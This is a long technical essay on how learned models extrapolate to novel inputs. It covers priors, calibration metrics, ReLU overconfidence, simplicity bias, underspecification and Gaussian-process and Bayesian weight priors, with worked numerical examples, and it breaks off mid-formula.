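# Priors and Confidence for Learned Systems on Novel Inputs

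## Why data alone cannot say how to extrapolate

Machine learning means fitting a rule to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. A programmer collects inputs with their correct answers, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those answers. The examples come from a particular source, such as certain cameras, hospitals, or decades of weather. Statisticians describe this source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. A well-trained model usually does about as well on new inputs from the same source as it did in testing. But many models are used on inputs from outside that source. A driving system trained on daytime images has to work at night, and a weather model has to forecast a heatwave hotter than any on record.

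An input is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. The points constrain the curve closely within that interval, but infinitely many continuations beyond it fit them equally well. The model's output there depends on assumptions that its designers built in, knowingly or not. These assumptions are called the model's prior, or inductive bias.

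### Kinds of novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three ways an input can be novel. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a camera image of a pedestrian is darker at night, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". With a new class, the system meets something for which it has no label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a classifier that has no bicycle category, so every answer it can give is wrong. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, as when doctors redefine a diagnosis and a scan that used to count as healthy now counts as an early case.

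*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that when concept shift changes only the labelling rule, the images look exactly as before, so no test on unlabelled images can reveal the change. A detection score (a number meant to flag unfamiliar inputs) that is computed from the inputs alone therefore cannot detect this kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, the old examples remain correct, but they help only with the kinds of inputs they cover. Suppose night scenes made up 2% of the training images but make up half of the images in use. An engineer can give the night examples more weight and estimate the error rate for the new mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that the relation between input and answer must stay the same and the old inputs must cover the new ones. If the training set had no night scenes, the engineer would have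 no night examples to reweight and could not estimate the error rate this way.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

Probability theory gives an exact account of what happens where the data run out. Write w for one candidate rule (in a neural network, one setting of all the weights) and D for the training data. The prior p(w) is the weight on each rule before the data arrive. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the weight afterwards:

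p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / ∫ p(D|w′) p(w′) dw′

Here p(D|w), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed answers if rule w is true. For a new input x, the probability of each answer y is an average over all the rules, each counted by its posterior weight:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The result is the predictive distribution, and the averaging is called Bayesian model averaging. The prior can be defined over a network's weights or, as in a Gaussian process, directly over functions. Ordinary training keeps a single w instead of averaging, but many settings of w fit the data, and the training procedure's preference among them acts as an implied prior.

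Take a small example. In a set of training photographs every bus is red and every lorry is white. Rule A goes by shape and rule B by colour. The designer thinks shape the likelier guide and gives A a prior weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. Both rules label every training photograph correctly, so both have the same likelihood, L, and L cancels:

p(A|D) = 0.7L / (0.7L + 0.3L) = 0.7

A million more photographs of red buses and white lorries would not change the weights on the two rules. For a white bus, rule A gives "bus" and rule B gives "lorry", so the predictive probability of "bus" is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. That figure comes entirely from the prior, so a designer who had started with 0.2 on shape would get 0.2 from the same data. A single labelled photograph of a white bus, however, would eliminate rule B.

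The same thing happens inside real networks. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved that if a weight never affects the predictions on the training data, and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, then its posterior is identical to its prior. Their example is MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. The weights that multiply those pixels have no effect on the network's output, so the data carry no information about them. If a test image has specks in the corners, those weights affect the prediction for the first time.

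Networks trained in the ordinary way, without averaging, show the effect too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. One training recipe can yield many models that score equally well on held-out examples from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment.

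### No free lunch

A learner that gives every possible rule the same weight learns nothing about inputs it has not seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen, and at any unseen input exactly one in k of those rules gives each answer. Under a uniform prior, every answer at every unseen input therefore has predictive probability 1/k, however large m grows.

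In one worked example, the possible inputs and answers are the 19 whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner is shown that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that the function returns its input, so 0 goes to 0. But the function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking remainders after division by 19, also fits these three observations and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, and an equal number of those functions give each of the 19 possible answers at 0.

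Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems, and the first versions date from the 1990s. David Wolpert, who proved several of them, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject that reading. They argue that giving every conceivable world equal weight in the average is not neutral, because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the narrower conclusion that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must contain a bias, and that no such procedure works in every world. How well a procedure generalises then depends on how well its bias fits the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this fit as the alignment between the algorithm and the actual distribution of target functions.

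Choosing a prior because it worked well on earlier problems is itself learning, so it also needs a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to this choice. They imagine a population of creatures that each compute one fixed function and die when they answer wrongly. After three days of selection on the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day, unless some functions were more common than others in the original population.

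Researchers still disagree about what justifies a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald hold that the user supplies the bias anew for each application, and that learning theory can then show that an algorithm does well relative to that choice. Ebtekar and colleagues want a general answer and propose a preference for short programs, where length is judged relative to everything the learner already has available. Their ideal learner cannot be computed. On either view, the training data do not determine the choice between the shape rule and the colour rule.

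### Scoring a stated confidence

If the prior decides, it matters whether the resulting confidence deserves trust. The usual test is calibration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured it by sorting n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, comparing accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to bin size. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

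ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy and the second has none, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The ECE depends on the choice of bins.

A model can also achieve perfect calibration, and so a low ECE, by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, as Valdenegro-Toro notes. That confidence is useless for telling good predictions from bad. Proper scores avoid this problem because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score of one prediction is Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)², where pₖ is the stated probability of answer k and oₖ is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The log score is −log p(true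 answer). Lower is better for both. When an event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is 2[q(1−p)² + (1−q)p²], which is smallest at p = q.

Suppose two forecasters are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One always states 0.75, while the other states 0.95 on the easy half and 0.55 on the hard half, and is right at those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second forecaster is more informative and scores better on expected Brier score, with 0.295 against 0.375 (lower is better). The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. Putting 0.99 on a wrong answer gives a penalty of 1.96 under the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, and 4.6 under the log score (with natural logarithms), which has no upper limit.

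### Why good calibration does not carry over

All these measures are averages over a test set, so changing a model's outputs only on inputs outside that set does not change its ECE, Brier score or log score. The bus classifier is fully confident and always right on red buses and white lorries whether its prior weight on shape is 0.7 or 0.2, so we cannot tell from those results which weight is better for a white bus.

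Real models with nearly the same calibration on clean data can differ widely on degraded data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn a satellite picture into features for a small classifier. They tested the encoders first on clean pictures and then under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had a clean ECE of 0.023, and general-purpose encoders had one of 0.024. At the third of five cloud levels, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25. Across all four classification datasets, the encoders' calibration ranking on clean pictures had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking at that cloud level, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Nearly all the error was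 overconfidence.

Engineers often recalibrate a trained model by adjusting its confidences to fit held-back examples. Guo and colleagues found that a very simple adjustment works well, but they assumed that the held-back examples and the test data come from the same distribution. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that such adjustments still help under mild image corruption but can leave a model worse calibrated than before under severe shift. Calibration on familiar data is thus some evidence about slightly altered inputs only if we already assume that slight alterations matter little, which is also a prior.

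### Two sources of uncertainty

A probability of 0.7 for a white bus reflects a different kind of uncertainty from a probability of 0.7 for a biased coin. The coin's uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the coin's bias is known exactly. The uncertainty about the bus is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which rule is right. The standard way to separate the two is to use entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution in bits. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies under each rule, and the epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the rule. Together they make up the total entropy, which is 0.88 bits for the white bus. All of it is epistemic, since each rule gives a definite answer and the aleatoric part is therefore zero.

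Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proved that this definition conflicts with the standard measure. In Young's construction, every training input comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. The uncertainty about the second region is one bit, all of it epistemic, and no number of training examples from the first region reduces it. One observation from the second region removes it. If a small fraction η of the training examples comes from the second region, the uncertainty eventually falls, but n examples barely reduce it unless η is at least about 1/n.

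Some researchers would drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms cannot express all the ideas people use them for. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms but asks anyone who uses them to name the resource that could reduce the uncertainty. The second proposal is more useful for novel inputs, because the resource is data from somewhere else, and often nobody can get it before the system has to act.

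### When to answer and when to abstain

Acting includes the option of declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining scores 0. A system with confidence p expects p − c(1−p) from answering, which is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 4, and 0.99 for c = 99. With c = 4, answering "bus" at 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the classifier should abstain. If the designer had put 0.9 on shape, with the same photographs, the expected score would be +0.5 and the classifier should answer.

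The rule gives good decisions only if p matches how often the system is right on the inputs it receives. Under the heaviest cloud, the encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested averaged 15% accuracy but remained overconfident, and setting aside the least confident predictions still left confident mistakes. With c = 4, a system that answered every image at that accuracy would average −3.25 per image, compared with zero for one that always abstained.

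## What trained networks do far from their data

Most neural networks have a prior that nobody wrote down. An engineer picks an architecture (the arrangement of layers and the formulas inside them), sets the weights to small random numbers, and runs gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. Multiple settings of the weights can fit those examples well, and the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together determine which one training produces.

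In one idealised case the implied prior has an exact form. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, start from an earlier result about extremely wide networks trained until their error stops falling. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction of such a network at a new input x is

E[f(x)] = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Y

where X and Y are the training inputs and answers. The function Θ, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at another. The formula is also the average prediction of a Gaussian process with prior Θ, and Θ depends only on the architecture. Choosing the layers of a very wide network therefore amounts to choosing a prior over functions.

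Real networks have limited width, and their random starting weights affect how they behave after training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seed, to answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned both answers, but each behaved differently between 0 and 1, where they had no examples. When the researchers added a little random noise to the training inputs, which put some data into the gap, the networks became much more predictable there.

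### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the best-known result about confidence on remote inputs. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit fₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

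pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx travels outwards from the origin along a ray. As long as no ReLU switches on or off along the way, the whole network computes one linear formula, Vx + a. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. The ray therefore crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one for good. From there on, the logit of class k is

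fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ is the row of V for that class. Each logit is now a straight line in α with slope vₖ·x. If one slope is larger than all the others, that logit outgrows them, the gaps widen in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows in any region. Ties for the largest slope then occur only in exceptional directions, which is why the result holds for almost every ray and not for every one.

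Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero. The confidence at distance d is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5d)), which is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. The training data affect these values only by setting the slope of 0.5.

Recalibration does not help. Temperature scaling, which worked well for Guo and colleagues on familiar data, divides every logit by the same constant. A constant of 2 halves the gap between logits, so the classifier reaches a probability of 0.99995 at distance 40 instead of 20. Radial basis function networks behave differently because each unit's response fades with distance from one training point. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, such a network's probabilities approach 1/K for each of K classes.

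Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled up, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects a classifier. They scaled up images of random noise until the network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range, and both networks still gave more than 98% of the images over 95% confidence.

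### Training for low confidence

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective and leaves the architecture unchanged. Half of each training batch consists of noise images. A search changes the pixels of each noise image by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to find the version on which the network is most confident, and the penalty is the logarithm of that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one with the penalty.

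| Images shown | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other classes) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.4% with it and 8.9% without. But it had no effect on photographs that resemble the training images but show something else, which are the novel inputs a deployed classifier is most likely to receive. The penalty also postpones the behaviour in the theorem without removing it, because the network still consists of ReLUs. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The next section describes a Bayesian method for addressing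 the problem by averaging over possible weights.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Five years later a group at Berkeley reported nearly the opposite behaviour. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became more novel, predictions moved towards a single constant. The constant was close to the best answer that a model could give without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

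f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training answers. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training set, so it gives each of ten equally common classes 0.1. For a model that predicts a number and a variance, f* is the mean and variance of the training answers.

The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. To measure novelty, Kang and colleagues trained a small separate model to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. A score of 0.5 meant that it could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant that it always could. As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant, for both convolutional networks and transformers and under three different losses. In the models that also predicted a variance, the variance went up, so the outputs were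 not simply shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. After training, W responds strongly only to the few directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. The features of a novel input lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller, and this reduction compounds from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the researchers set all features at a late layer to zero and computed the network's output, it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

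Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and equal biases, and on a familiar photograph the logit of the right class exceeds each of the others by 8. Its confidence is 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁸) = 0.997. If the features of an unfamiliar photograph are smaller, so that the gap is 2, the confidence falls to 0.45, and with no gap it is 0.1.

Theory supports part of this account. For a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, Kang and colleagues proved that features have little effect on the output unless they lie close to one particular direction in each layer. They also showed that the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but this is not guaranteed.

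The constant prediction that a network falls back on far from its data is not always cautious. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, a classifier that falls back on class frequencies will call a scan from an unfamiliar machine healthy with 99% confidence. The designer can change the fallback by changing what the model predicts. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that falls back on these values will abstain. As noise increased, these models abstained more often, and they earned higher rewards on novel images than ordinary classifiers, which never abstained.

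The drift has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered digits adversarially, changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The altered digits produced larger features than normal ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A model that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted as expected when the photographs were blurred, but random specks had the reverse effect and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

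### How the two results fit together

Hein and colleagues moved away from the data by making inputs larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs of normal size with unfamiliar content. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu had already pointed out this difference in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021). If z is the vector of features in the last layer, the logit of class k is wₖ·z, ignoring the bias. Doubling z doubles the gaps between logits and raises confidence, while halving z lowers it. Scaling up an input eventually scales up z as well. An unfamiliar picture contains few of the patterns the network's filters detect, so z tends to be small. The specks on the faces fit the same account, because they contained plenty of a pattern the network responded to.

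Softmax confidence is therefore a better warning sign than the theorem alone suggests. Pearce and colleagues cite results in which a random novel image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one 75% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Failures came more often from overlap, in which a novel image produced features much like those of a training class, than from extrapolation. Overlap would also explain why the penalty of Hein and colleagues did not help with the CIFAR-100 photographs.

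Models that output an unrestricted number can still produce values that grow without limit far from their data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond the data, a ReLU network continues roughly along its last straight piece, 6x − 9, which gives 111 at x = 20 instead of 400. The output of a network using the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, grew without limit in both directions, even though a single GELU levels off on one side. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. By contrast, a ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates almost perfectly if the training interval includes the corner at zero, because the function consists of two straight pieces and the network's prior happens to be correct.

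Large modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the average output within a fixed bound on every possible input. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. However, the worst-case bound increases with the number of training examples, and a bounded answer can still be wrong. Rocha and colleagues consider an output that drifts to a plausible middling value more dangerous in one respect than one that becomes extreme, because it arouses less suspicion.

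Recent work also finds a constant default in foundation models for tables, which are transformers that predict a new row's label from a table of labelled rows. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that every sufficiently remote row gets the same prediction, assuming that the model's attention to the labelled rows no longer depends on the new one. Accuracy on such rows is then the share whose true label matches that prediction. *TrustMix* (2026) lets the user choose the default instead. It leaves the trained model unchanged and shifts its predictions towards the chosen distribution as an input's features move away from those of the training data. The method assumes that predictions are worse for inputs with unusual features. This held on the tasks tested, but a novel input whose features overlap with familiar ones would get little correction. Language models also have default answers, which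 a later section examines.

### Simplicity bias

The results so far concern inputs in which a network finds little it can use. The white bus in the previous section posed a different problem, because its colour and shape were both clearly visible but suggested different answers. When features conflict like this, trained networks tend to follow whichever one allows the simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias.

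Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to test how strongly networks favour simple features. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. In one class a zero always appeared with a car, and in the other a one always appeared with a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs between images had no effect on the outputs, but shuffling the digits instead left the outputs with no information about the class. The networks ignored the photographs even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%. A network like this remains highly confident when the photograph contradicts the digit, so its confidence can't be used to detect the conflict. On the bus data, the same bias would lead a network to rely on colour and confidently answer "lorry".

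Researchers disagree about the source of the bias. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) attributes it to gradient descent, which favours features that are easy to optimise. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes it to the architecture, particularly ReLUs, because random networks already favour simple functions before any training. The two explanations are compatible. The bias also helps in many cases. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, studied image-generating diffusion models on combinations missing from the training data. The model that generalised as people expect was typically the simplest one consistent with the data. Their theory requires the true rule to be simpler than its rivals, or at least rules of similar simplicity to give similar predictions. The colour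 and shape rules in the bus example meet neither condition.

More data can change which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the colour rule is right on 95% of the training photographs and the shape rule on all of them. Correcting the colour rule takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so if the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter total after about 7,000 photographs. If the colour rule makes no mistakes in training, it gives the shorter total however many photographs there are. This account predicts that more data makes a model more robust in some regimes and less robust in others. Robustness could fall, for instance, when the complex feature is the unreliable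 one.

In practice, networks can keep using a simple rule for a long time during training. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave networks a simple feature that was 95% accurate and complex features that were perfectly accurate. The networks used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy, although they had enough examples to learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

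### Underspecification

Networks share a simplicity bias. Where this bias does not determine which solution a network learns, chance does. This leads to underspecification, the divergence between equally good models mentioned in the previous section. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions on shifted data.

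McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A rule based only on shared words gets every such pair wrong, and the ordinary test could not show which copies had learned one.

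Image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on familiar kinds of images can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compares 50 networks differing only in random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two of the networks gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase comes from low accuracy, because two networks that both misclassify an image can choose different wrong labels.

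Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the same work, networks that first trained on a much larger image collection disagreed on 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) repeated the sentence task with models of several sizes, on a broader set of trick pairs where guessing scores 50%. The smallest model, with 4.4 million weights, scored 50%, and a version of BERT with 340 million scored 78%. Across runs, the larger model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on the trick pairs and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

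Stated confidence can vary between runs in the same way. The underspecification study also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, absent from the training data, their calibration curves differed markedly.

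## Choosing a prior over weights, functions or simulated tasks

Nobody chose the priors of the networks in the previous section. A designer can also specify a prior explicitly, most directly by putting it on functions with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer specifies it mainly through a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ before any data arrive. The mean function is usually set to zero.

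After training inputs X with noisy answers y, the prediction at a new input x is again Gaussian, with mean m(x) and variance v(x):

m(x) = k(x,X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x,x) − k(x,X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X,x)

K contains the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed answers. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks when x is strongly correlated with the training inputs. The variance formula does not include the answers y, so with a fixed kernel a surprising answer does not widen the error bars.

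Two kernels give different predictions at x = 3 from a single observation, y = 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.1. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x−x′)²/2), makes nearby values similar and distant values unrelated. It gives k(3,1) = 0.135, so the mean is 0.135/1.1 = 0.12 and the variance is 1 − 0.135²/1.1 = 0.98, which shows that the observation has almost no influence at that distance. The linear kernel, xx′, allows only straight lines through the origin. It gives k(3,1) = 3, a mean of 3/1.1 = 2.73 and a variance of 9 − 9/1.1 = 0.82. At x = 10, the squared-exponential kernel predicts 0 with variance 1, and the linear kernel predicts 9.09 with variance 9.09.

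The observation does not favour either kernel, because both have k(1,1) = 1 and so gave y = 1 the same probability in advance. A second observation of 2.7 at x = 3 would favour the linear kernel by about 23 to 1. Similarly, one photograph of a white bus would settle the choice between shape and colour.

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, write that Gaussian processes give some of the best uncertainty estimates available, but that their mean predictions are often worse than a neural network's. The exact formulas are also slow to compute on large datasets, because the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of training examples. For these reasons, much research tries to give neural networks an explicit prior.

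### Independent Gaussian priors on the weights

The usual prior gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Izmailov and colleagues tested this prior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the true posterior closely. They compared the averaged predictions of the sampled networks with those of a single network at the posterior's highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights also tries to find. The average was over five percentage points more accurate than the single network on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated copies it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

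The cause is the one given in the first section: a weight attached to a dead pixel, which is black in every training image, keeps its prior. The proof takes one line. Let w be such a weight and R all the others. The likelihood does not depend on w, and the prior treats w as independent of R, so

p(w,R|D) ∝ p(D|R) p(R) p(w)

The factor p(w) comes through unchanged, so every sampled network has a random value at w.

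Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise raises 100 dead pixels to a brightness of 0.5. Together these pixels add a random amount to a neuron's input, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. In a linear model, these amounts would cancel when averaged over many sampled networks, but a ReLU sets negative inputs to 0. A neuron that would otherwise have received an input of 0 therefore outputs 0.2 on average, and later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit. Gaussian process regression mostly avoids this problem because its model is linear in its parameters, so its average prediction is the same as that of the single best fit.

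The single best-fit network avoids this problem for a different reason. The posterior is highest where w takes its most probable prior value, zero, so this network ignores the dead pixels. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, benefit in the same way. The benefit comes mainly from the penalty on large weights. Without it, gradient descent leaves w at its random starting value. However, a network that ignores the corners of an image cannot become less confident when something unexpected appears there.

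Dead pixels are an extreme case of a broader problem. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues proved the same for any linear relation that holds across every training input. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, the relation has to hold in every patch the filter covers.

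The theory predicts that noise does more harm than rotating or shifting an image, because noise breaks the linear relations between pixels, while rotations and shifts tend to preserve them. As predicted, Bayesian averages did comparatively well on rotated and shifted digits and badly on noisy ones. Changing the shape of the prior did not solve the problem. Under simulated fog and changed brightness, a convolutional network with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing on MNIST digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

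Izmailov and colleagues did better by changing the prior's variance in particular directions. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels. It allows large weights along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, but its variance is only ε along directions in which they never vary, so the sampled weights there stay near zero. EmpCov made Bayesian averages competitive with deep ensembles on several kinds of shift, though they still did worse than the single network on photographs with altered contrast. A convolutional network on MNIST gained little until the researchers added a second constraint.

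EmpCov encodes the assumption that whatever never varied in training is irrelevant. This is sensible for specks in the corner of a scanned digit, but would be a mistake for a warning lamp that happened to stay off while the training data were collected.

### Bounding confidence with a Gaussian approximation

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took several hours on eight graphics processors even for the small networks in these experiments. The Laplace approximation is much cheaper and starts from a network that is already trained. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give a short derivation. Let ℒ(θ) be the training loss including the penalty on large weights, which equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. At the trained weights θ* the slope of ℒ is zero, so close to θ*

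ℒ(θ) ≈ ℒ(θ*) + ½ (θ−θ*)ᵀ H (θ−θ*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Taking the exponential of −ℒ gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. A weight gets a small variance if changing it would quickly raise the loss. A weight that never affected the training predictions keeps its prior variance.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used such Gaussians to address the theorem that a ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its data. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately

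p(y=1|x) ≈ s( f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x)) )

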